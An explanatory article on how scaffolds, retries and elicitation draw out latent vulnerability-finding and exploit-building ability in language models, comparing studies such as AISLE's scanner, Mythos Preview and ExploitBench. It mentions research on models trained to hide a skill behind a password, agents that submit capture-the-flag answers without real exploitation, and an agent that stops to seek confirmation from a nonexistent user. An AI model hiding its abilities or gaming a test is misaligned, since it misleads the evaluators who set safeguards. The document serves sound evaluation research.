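# How much dangerous cyber capability stays latent until simple scaffolding draws it out

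## What it means for a capability to be latent

A latent capability of an AI model is something the trained model could do under some affordable setup but that nobody has yet seen it do. Latent capabilities matter in computer security because developers and governments test language models for hacking skill and use the results to help decide how widely to release a model and how strong its safeguards must be (the training and filters that make a deployed model refuse or limit harmful help). A model that fails a hacking test may later pass it without being retrained, because somebody has written a fairly simple program around it.

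*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a real case involving buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a stretch of memory than fits there. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of these flaws on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google's Project Naptime then put a new program around the same model, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several.

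A jump like that can have several causes. The model may have had the ability all along but lacked something ordinary in the first test, such as a way to run code and see the result. It may have needed a few more tries. But the new program may also have supplied hacking knowledge the model lacked, and in some tests a model passes without hacking anything because it finds the answer in the test environment.

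### Scaffolds and elicitation

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. The program around it that turns that text into action is called a scaffold, or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an "agent" always tests the scaffold and the model together. The system that passes or fails therefore includes the model, its scaffold, its budget and whatever human expertise went into them. The vocabulary is not settled, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes, and Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for different software, which hands out the tasks and grades the answers.

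Most scaffolds have the same general parts, none of them specific to hacking. They give the model tools, typically a command line, a way to run code and sometimes the internet. They show it error messages and program output so that it can adjust. Many divide the work, either by having the model break a task into steps or by running several copies that criticise one another. They allow repeated attempts and keep some memory of what has failed. They also check results, so that a good answer isn't lost among many bad ones. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, covers nearly all of these parts.

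Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform a task as well as it can, for example by building a scaffold, improving the prompts or training the model further. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. But evaluators do not always want maximum elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends elicitation only to a level relevant to what the test is meant to measure.

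### Terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident. An exploit is a working attack built on a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, though CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists rival definitions, including one that depends instead on whether a fix exists.

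Hacking tests take several forms. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break a small practice program to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. A cyber range is a larger target, a simulated computer network where testers can run attacks safely. Other tests use real software and a crash oracle, an automatic check for whether an input crashed the program. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes, relies on the same kind of check.

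*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle from 1,507 old vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The model reads the code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the unpatched version of the program and does not crash the patched one. This is a strict test of whether the model has triggered the right flaw, but it doesn't test exploitation, since turning a crash into an attack useful to the attacker takes further work.

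### What a pass and a failure prove

A model that breaks into a practice machine has shown that it can, so Barnett and Thiergart treat a success as a lower bound on the model's ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with hacking. In the CyberGym experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini solved under 3% of the tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, even though there was no user. Anthropic advises teams that build agents that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is most likely broken.

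A model can also have an ability that ordinary tests don't detect at all. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tested which elicitation methods could recover it. Those models are artificial, but the researchers note that people have drawn latent capabilities out of ordinary models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

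A test score is a lower bound on what the model can do, provided that the passes are genuine. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reconstructed capture-the-flag runs step by step and found evidence of real exploitation behind only 62–87% of the flags that models submitted. For the rest, the model may have remembered the answer or looked it up. Scores can also be too high when evaluators tune a scaffold on the same tasks they later report, which NAAIMES ranks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Even a sound lower bound applies only to the practice tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real targets do not come from a standard test set, and they expect that performance outside the test could be significantly higher.

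### A gap exists only relative to an effort

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance measured in a test and the performance that a specified, greater elicitation effort would reach. The effort must be specified because the size of the gap depends on it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a test configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the capability.

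UK AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can pay for. Even with the same model and the same published score, the gap between that score and what an attacker can get from the model is different for a student with a free scaffold and a weekend than for an intelligence service with specialists and months to work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes using the effort a motivated bad actor would plausibly make as the standard. It also concedes that there will always be some further way to improve the result, so the procedure doesn't define when the evaluator should stop.

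In an example with invented numbers, a model takes a test of 40 tasks. It solves 6 (15%) with scaffold A and 14 (35%) with scaffold B. Four tasks are on both lists, so the model solves 6 + 14 − 4 = 16 tasks, or 40%, with at least one of the scaffolds. An evaluator who used only scaffold A would understate the model's *known* ability by 25 percentage points. An evaluator who used only scaffold B would understate it by 5 points, because the model solved two tasks with A that it did not solve with B. It is unknown how many of the other 24 tasks the model would solve with a third scaffold.

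Published results show measured capability rising with the effort spent drawing it out. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), most of them at the security vendor Alias Robotics, ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 capture-the-flag tasks. The weakest scaffold solved 7 tasks, the two best solved 15 each, and four scaffolds together solved 17. The weakest cost $727 for the whole set and one of the best cost $1,713, so the solve rate rose 24 percentage points for about $1,000 more. Running all four cost $8,841, about $7,000 more for another 6 points. In CyberGym, four scaffolds around OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had similar scores, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best single result.

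Some of the gain in such combinations may be plain repetition, because four scaffolds also means four tries at every task.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and that attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of failing once is 1 − *p*. The chance of failing *k* times running is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

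1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Researchers write this quantity as pass@k. With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 50, it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A user who tries 50 times is therefore more likely than not to complete a task that the model fails 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would have about an 82% chance of seeing no success.

The point at which a model "cannot" do something is therefore a matter of convention. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, an even chance of success takes roughly 700 attempts. Whether that is affordable depends on the cost of each attempt and how long it may run.

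The formula overestimates the chance of success when attempts resemble each other. A model that misreads a program will often misread it the same way next time. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction, which replaces *k* with an effective number of attempts, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts. With a correlation of only 0.1, fifty attempts are equivalent to about eight and a half, and the 64% falls to about 16%. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because a scaffold with memory can learn from its failures and do better on later attempts.

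A subtler mistake is to use a benchmark's average score as *p*. If a model solves four of 100 tasks half the time and never solves the other 96, its average success rate is 2%, as before, but fifty attempts at each task will raise the share it solves only to 4%. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between this case and one where every task has the same chance of success. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that repetition alone raised the share of real software bugs a model could fix from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If every bug had offered the same 15.9% chance, 250 independent attempts would have solved practically all of them.

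*When More Sampling Hurts (2026)* works out how variation in task difficulty affects the number of attempts needed to reduce the failure rate. When all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, each halving of the failure rate takes a fixed number of further attempts (about 34 at a per-attempt success rate of *p* = 0.02). When difficulty varies widely, each halving multiplies the number of attempts by a fixed factor, which can be large, and tasks beyond the model's ability stay unsolved however many attempts it makes.

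All of this assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. Brown and colleagues found that gains carried over directly to performance where a machine can verify the answer, as with code and formal proofs. Memory flaws can also be verified this way, because the crash oracle shows when an attempt has found one. Repeated attempts are harder for an intruder on a live network, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders and spoil the next one.

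### Drawing out ability and adding it

A scaffold that gives the model only a command line and a crash check contains almost no knowledge of hacking, so what the system achieves comes from the model. If a specialist with years of experience adds instructions on where flaws tend to lie and what to look at first, the system may do far better, but part of the skill then comes from the specialist.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting, or direct steering of the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Taken literally, this definition overstates what the model can do, because an expert's prompt can contain most of the solution. The paper does require that the behaviour survive small changes of wording, which rules out flukes but not prompts that supply much of the answer.

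A more promising idea is to measure how much information the model had to receive. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on examples. They add up how badly the model predicts each new example before training on it, then subtract how badly the fine-tuned model still predicts new examples of the same kind. The result is the information the model absorbed. *Bits That Count* reports that when an ability is already present, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of the model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues stress that a latent ability and a missing one can look identical before any training. The difference matters for safety because an actor with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes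 more data and compute.

Their measure applies to training, not scaffolds, but one can ask the same question about a scaffold, and CyberGym offers a rough answer. GPT-4.1 in one fixed scaffold reproduced 3.5% of the target vulnerabilities from the code alone, and about 9% when also given a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. The description gave the model no general knowledge of hacking, only information that somebody else had already discovered. The better score is therefore evidence that the model can reproduce a known flaw, but little evidence about whether it could have found one.

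Ordinary feedback blurs the line further, because a model can learn a skill during a task from the error messages it receives. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models (2024)* concludes that with an efficient enough setup, it is no longer clear whether the setup revealed an ability or induced a new one, and warns that evaluators may then overestimate the model's abilities. The difference doesn't matter to the victim of an attack, but it affects how many people could mount one. If the scaffold supplies the expertise, only experts who can write it can carry out the attack, until one of them publishes it and anyone with access to the model can use it.

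## The view that cheap tools can draw out much more

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company kept from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The security company AISLE soon published a reply arguing that much of this ability already existed in models anyone could use, including small and cheap ones, and that most people lacked a good system to put around them.

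The clearest advocate of this view is Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE. Fort has a commercial interest in it, since AISLE sells such a system (the AI developer Cohere bought the company in November 2026). Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* divides the work into stages that demand different things from a model: choosing which code to examine, spotting a flaw in it, weeding out false alarms, writing a repair and, for an attacker, building an exploit. If spotting a flaw in a short piece of code takes only modest intelligence, running a cheap model on every file in a project can cost less than running an expensive one on only the promising files. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later compared the choice to searching a huge building for lost keys, where a hundred ordinary people checking every room may do as well as one genius who guesses where to look.

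Fort notes that Anthropic used its own scaffold, so Mythos's results also came from a system, not from the model alone. Anthropic had Mythos rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, ran many copies of the model in parallel and checked their findings with a crash oracle.

AISLE's record from before the announcement somewhat supports the argument. In the second half of 2025, the company found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, some more than 25 years old. AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, but Fort writes that Anthropic's did not consistently beat the others.

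### Eight models and two old flaws

Anthropic had showcased a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. For its first study, in April 2026, AISLE extracted the code containing each flaw and showed it to eight small or cheap models. Six of them were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model got a single request and no tools.

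All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler, and the models' results on it varied widely. GPT-OSS-120b, the larger GPT-OSS model, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD's developers had made. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, produced a partial analysis. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

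In another test, AISLE showed more than 25 models a harmless snippet that looks like a classic vulnerability. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified it as safe, while GPT-OSS-120b and many larger commercial models wrongly flagged it as vulnerable. AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 pass it. Fort calls this kind of ability "jagged" because the models' ranking changes completely from task to task, and concludes that a company's lasting advantage is its system, not any one model.

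The obvious objection is that AISLE had already picked out the right function for the models, and finding that function among millions of lines is a large part of finding a flaw. Some of the prompts also hinted at what to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion thread about the study, compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort concedes the point and calls the scores an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but adds that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way. The scores aren't strictly an upper bound, because the models couldn't run code and usually had only one try.

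A reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six of the models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the unpatched code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored perfectly on AISLE's original FreeBSD test.

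With error rates like these, a model's report of a flaw is weak evidence that one exists. Suppose one function in a thousand is flawed. A model that catches every flaw but raises a false alarm on two thirds of sound functions would flag the flawed function and about 666 others. The real number of false alarms would surely be lower, because the two-thirds rate comes from freshly repaired functions, which resemble flawed ones far more than ordinary code does. But the example still shows why detection alone could not settle the argument.

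Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a counter-test without the hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models, including three flagship commercial ones, the whole file that contained each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. No model gave a fully correct account in any of the 80 runs, eight for each model on each flaw. When Semgrep cut the file down to the one relevant function, all three flagship models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run but still did not give a full account of it.

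Semgrep concludes that finding a vulnerability is far harder than confirming one that somebody else has found. But its experiment also partly supports Fort, because both halves used the same models and differed only in how much code the models were given. Semgrep itself recommends having conventional software pick out suspicious spots before a language model looks at them, which is a scaffold.

### A simple scanner over whole kernels

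In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the complaint about hand-picked code with nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple scanner. For each file, a cheap model first writes a short security briefing. A second request, which includes the briefing and worked examples of common flaws, asks for vulnerabilities. Further requests challenge each finding over several rounds, with a text search of the codebase as the only tool. A final request then produces a verdict. The scanner never runs the code, and the model doesn't choose where to look. AISLE published the program, so anyone can now use the security knowledge in its prompts.

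AISLE first tested the scanner on the single file with the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier patched-code test:

| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: patch recognised | Scanner, whole file: flaw found | Scanner, whole file: patch recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
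| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | – | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In total, the scanner caught the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the patched file. GPT-OSS-20b showed the most striking change, going from always wrong about the patched code to always right, though it then missed the flaw once. The scoring was lenient in that a run on the patched file counted as correct if it did not report this particular flaw, whatever else it reported.

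Semgrep also tested GPT-5.4 on the same file. Given a plain request, the model named the right function in two of eight runs, but inside AISLE's scanner it found the flaw in three of three. The two companies graded differently and did very few runs, but this is the closest any result in this dispute comes to comparing one model on one target with and without a scaffold.

AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scanner used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, with the same generic prompts for every file. The scan took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own triage, but many were wrong. AISLE's researchers reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, with help from stronger coding assistants.

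Fort lists two of these findings as confirmed bugs, in the same part of FreeBSD where Mythos had found its showcase flaw, and reports that the maintainer accepted one and was committing the fix. The scan also found a memory flaw about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating when Fort wrote. Model usage cost under $100 in total for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs.

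That figure leaves out the time of the people who reviewed the findings, and Fort calls the review essential. Fort also doesn't say what share of the 30 to 40 findings turned out to be real.

The scanner also missed a good deal. AISLE tried it on the OpenSSL vulnerabilities that its commercial system had found in 2025, and it reliably detected only a handful. Some went undetected by every model. Fort's results for the scanner do not include the subtle OpenBSD flaw, on which the small models had disagreed. When AISLE checked whether other models could also find the 26-year-old FreeBSD flaw, all six did so in at least two of three runs, but the cheapest model had already found that flaw, so it was not a random sample of the flaws in a kernel. The experiment shows that very cheap models can find some old, unreported flaws, but not what fraction they can find.

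### Replications by outsiders

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar repeated the test with models that run on a single consumer graphics card. (The blogger sells a course on such workflows.) clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files around the showcase flaw, using GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Both models appeared to miss the flaw. Gemma invented a safety check that the code did not contain, and GPT-OSS-20b's verdicts were too divided for the finding to pass.

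The misses were mostly due to chance. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the relevant file, and the finding survived GPT-OSS-20b's triage in 11 of 14 further tries. An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have concluded that Gemma lacked an ability it showed in 17 of 18 runs.

False alarms were the larger obstacle. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings that the scanner marked as valid. clearbluejar checked all of them against the source code and found one real defect, which was not the flaw the test was meant to find. Repeated scans help catch a flaw, but somebody then has to check the false alarms from every run.

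clearbluejar then added one more stage, in which the same model had to check whether an attacker could actually reach the suspected flaw. It cut the 30 findings to five, and it kept the showcase flaw in five runs out of five. GPT-OSS-20b's list shrank from 21 to four. The whole project cost about $12. clearbluejar designed the stage after seeing these very findings, however, so it may do less well on unfamiliar code.

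In November 1998, Niels Provos committed the OpenBSD code that contained the subtle flaw. In an August 2026 article for APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, Provos describes an open-source workflow for finding vulnerabilities. An orchestrating agent decides which specialised agent to use next, and all the agents share a written journal of what they have tried. They have to back up their guesses by running code, which AISLE's simple scanner never does.

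The replication of the OpenBSD flaw involved human help, and Provos already knew the flaw was there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the bug by reading the historical code but produced no working demonstration. Provos then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and, with some manual steering, got a demonstration that crashed a real copy of the system.

The later results are stronger evidence. After Provos improved the prompts and the journal, the workflow found previously unreported vulnerabilities and significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, all of which had been through years of fuzzing and security review. In one of those runs, Provos replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and changed nothing else. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely deployed library. An investigation of one moderately sized codebase cost about $30 with Sonnet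 and $150 with Opus. GLM 5.1's tokens were cheaper than Sonnet's, but it needed nearly three times as many, so it cost about the same.

Provos tried a smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, but it could not run the workflow at all. So Provos doesn't go quite as far as Fort, and argues that model quality still limits what a workflow can extract, though commodity models are now good enough to be useful. The two designs may also involve a trade-off. AISLE's scanner requires so little of a model at each step that it can use even one that can't produce properly formatted output. Provos's workflow can prove its findings, but it needs a model that can work through a long investigation.

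### The contest over curl

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations, and it has become a public testing ground for AI bug-finders. Its maintainers judge each report themselves. A vulnerability that they confirm gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, notes that the first Mythos scan of curl found a single low-severity problem. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, had received five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities from that scan, and four of them did not hold up. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better than the tools before it, and wrote that "All modern AI models are good at this now." But AISLE and others had already scanned curl and taken the easier bugs, so Stenberg cautioned against simply comparing counts.

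In later rounds, AISLE had the harder task of searching after Mythos. AISLE (2026) reports that it was credited with six of the 18 CVEs in curl's June release. On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that six of them earned CVEs in the next release, all of low severity. In *Daniel's week* (September 5, 2026), Stenberg confirmed that the release contained ten CVEs and that most of the reports still awaiting assessment came from AISLE.

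Stenberg then asked AISLE for a comprehensive review. In a press release, *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs* (2026), the company said it accounted for three quarters of the CVEs in the October release. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE's total had by then reached 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person had ever found in curl.

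This is good evidence that an empty report from one of the strongest models available did not mean the code was clean. It is weaker evidence that AISLE's system is better at finding flaws, because whoever searches last gets credit for flaws the others missed, and nobody knows what the others would have found on another attempt. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how, in November, after AISLE's audit, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs.

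The curl results also don't isolate the effect of a scaffold. Fort describes AISLE's models as widely available or derived from open-source ones, but also as "fine-tuned and scaffolded with care by security professionals". Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, so some of the skill may not have been latent in the original. People are also part of the system, and Stenberg credits AISLE's "team of skilled humans" for the accuracy of its reports. Fort's tallies for other projects have similar limits. On FreeBSD, Fort counts three public CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic over the same period. In OpenSSL's April 2026 release, Fort counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic, which the two companies had found independently. These counts don't measure how hard either company looked, and Fort notes that both may hold findings they have not published.

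### From finding a flaw to using it

Almost all of this evidence concerns finding flaws. Fort claims parity with Mythos only at that task, and writes that AISLE does not turn vulnerabilities into working exploits.

The first AISLE study asked the small models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's defences were missing. Fort graded the answers between B and A. But nobody built or ran any of the proposed attacks, and none of the models found the step Mythos had used to overcome the main practical obstacle. Fort concedes that Mythos is better at this kind of invention. He expects the gap to narrow once small models have tools and can experiment, but neither April study tested that. In the second, AISLE gave FreeBSD's security team a program that triggers the 26-year-old flaw, but not an exploit.

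To judge how severe the 18-year-old flaw was, Provos tried to build a working exploit with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the one that had found the flaw. The work got far enough to support a high severity rating before the model's safeguards led it to refuse further help. Because Opus 4.7 stopped at a refusal, it remains unknown whether it could have finished the exploit. The open-weight GLM 5.1 never attempted it.

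This gap in the evidence matters less for defenders, because they can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. An attacker who finds flaws with a cheap model still has to discard the false positives and build an exploit, using a stronger model or human skill if the cheap model can't do it.

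## The view that the model itself sets the limit

The opposing view is that new hacking abilities come from training a new model, and a simple scaffold only reveals them. If so, replacing the model inside an unchanged scaffold should change the results dramatically, and improving the scaffold around an unchanged model should soon stop helping. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on turning a known flaw into a working exploit, the stage that AISLE's studies left out.

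### One scaffold, two generations of models

When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, it ran the model in a scaffold it had already used with earlier models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how each copy of the model worked in a container cut off from the internet, where it could read the code, run it and use ordinary debugging tools. Each copy started with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. Almost nothing in this set-up is specific to hacking, so much of the skill can't have come from it.

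Anthropic tested two models on exploiting known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web pages' code. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws itself but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The target was a test program that imitates part of Firefox without the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real browser.

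Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, once from each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale of severity, from a basic crash (step 1) to complete control of the program (step 5). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached step 1 in 150 to 175 cases, step 2 in about 100 and step 3 in one, and neither got any further. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at steps 1 and 2, roughly two to four times as many as the older models. It also produced a handful at steps 3 and 4 and took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

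A fairly ordinary improvement can produce such a jump if an exploit needs many steps in a row. In an invented example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time completes the whole chain in 0.6% of attempts (0.6^10). At 90% per step, it completes the chain in 35% of attempts.

By the same arithmetic, a scaffold that can check each step and let the model try up to three times would raise the success rate per step from 60% to 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. The model would then complete the chain 52% of the time without any retraining. But retries don't help if the model can never do one of the steps, so much of the disagreement depends on whether older models fail at exploits because many steps are unreliable or because there is one step they can't do at all.

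*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic experiment, provides some evidence on this. It gave several Claude models recent security patches and let them work backwards to the flaws, with a command line and a text editor as their main tools. On 18 Firefox patches, Opus 4.8, a newer public model, triggered 11 of the flaws and built two working exploits, while Mythos Preview triggered 14 and built eight. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the models had no source code, Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws but gained full control of the system through none of them, while Mythos Preview triggered 18 and gained full control through eight.

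In several of the Windows trials, Opus 4.8 built the main parts of an exploit but could not join them together. This looks more like failure at one late stage than a complete lack of skill. A better scaffold might help with that stage, though nobody in this experiment tried one. Xiao and colleagues concede that such exploits have probably been possible for a while, given enough time and "a good enough harness", but argue that the volume and speed are new.

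### ExploitBench and its three arms

The academic benchmark *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests both predictions because it varies the model and the scaffold separately. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and many other programs, with V8's normal defences left on. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model could have found the flaw.

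Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit on time or money would penalise models with slow or expensive providers. Every model made three attempts at each flaw, and the headline results combine the best of the three.

Most earlier benchmarks recorded only a pass or a fail. ExploitBench has automatic checks for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers:

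- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the flaw
- gaining limited control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such flaws
- gaining control beyond the sandbox
- taking over the program, up to running code of the attacker's choice

The checks use secret values that change each round, so a model can't pass by claiming success or reusing an earlier answer.

The first of the three arms is the bare model, which still has a scaffold in the sense used here, because it can run commands and submit work for grading any number of times. The second adds coaching through automatic messages that tell the model to submit something if it hasn't done so for fifty turns, to consolidate its work when three quarters of the budget is gone, and to continue if it stops early. These messages contain no hacking knowledge. The third arm runs the model in its vendor's own tool. Lee and Brumley ran this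 arm only for GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws as a bare model and on 16 with coaching. None of the eight public models achieved it on any flaw under either condition, and GPT-5.5 in Codex achieved it on one. Lee and Brumley conclude that changing the scaffold gained one capability on one flaw, while changing the model gained full code execution on 18. They also argue that the public models did not simply run out of turns, because their failed attempts ended at widely varying points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit.

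Coaching affected models very differently. With it, GPT-5.5 gained at least limited control on 22 flaws, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, though technical failures often cut those runs short. A scaffold that helps one model can therefore lead an evaluator to underestimate another.

### A fourth set-up

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the benchmark, gives different totals: full code execution on 21 flaws for Mythos Preview and two for the best public model. The 21 are the flaws that Mythos Preview exploited in at least one of the first two arms. The public model's second flaw appears in the online leaderboard that Lee and Brumley maintain, which includes a set-up missing from the preprint. GPT-5.5 exploited that flaw using Codex combined with coaching, so two is the right figure for the fuller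 set of results.

The extra set-up affects more than the count. The table shows, for each stage, the number of flaws out of 41 on which each system got at least that far. It combines the preprint's figures with a tally of the leaderboard's results for the added set-up.

| System | Limited control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, bare model | 13 | 2 | 0 |
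| GPT-5.5 with coaching | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex with coaching | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, bare model | 35 | 21 | 18 |

GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on ten flaws when it had both a general coding tool and automatic reminders, an ability that neither scaffold brought out alone. It had almost never got past the sandbox in the first three set-ups, and those results would naturally have suggested that this step was beyond the model. Combining the scaffolds also raised its average score across all 16 capabilities from 29% to 41%, which closed nearly a third of the gap to Mythos Preview's 68%.

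This illustrates why similar results in a few scaffolds don't establish a limit. But the combination still achieved full code execution on only two flaws. Nobody ran Mythos Preview on this benchmark in its own vendor's tool, where it might also have improved.

The two systems also differed greatly in cost, despite having the same number of turns. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average, while one by GPT-5.5 in Codex cost about $10, so one Mythos attempt cost as much as roughly twenty by GPT-5.5. Nobody has published what GPT-5.5 would achieve with twenty times as many attempts. If its attempts tend to fail at the same point, it may achieve little more than it did with three.

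### ExploitGym's larger sample

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) follows up CyberGym and covers more kinds of software. Its 898 tasks are built from known flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code can reach, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw and not an easier one. The main results come from runs with standard defences switched off.

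Each model ran in the scaffold that its developer recommends, so a comparison between companies mixes the effect of the model with that of the scaffold. But several models shared a scaffold:

| Scaffold | Model | Tasks solved with the intended flaw | Tasks solved with any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 |
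| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 |
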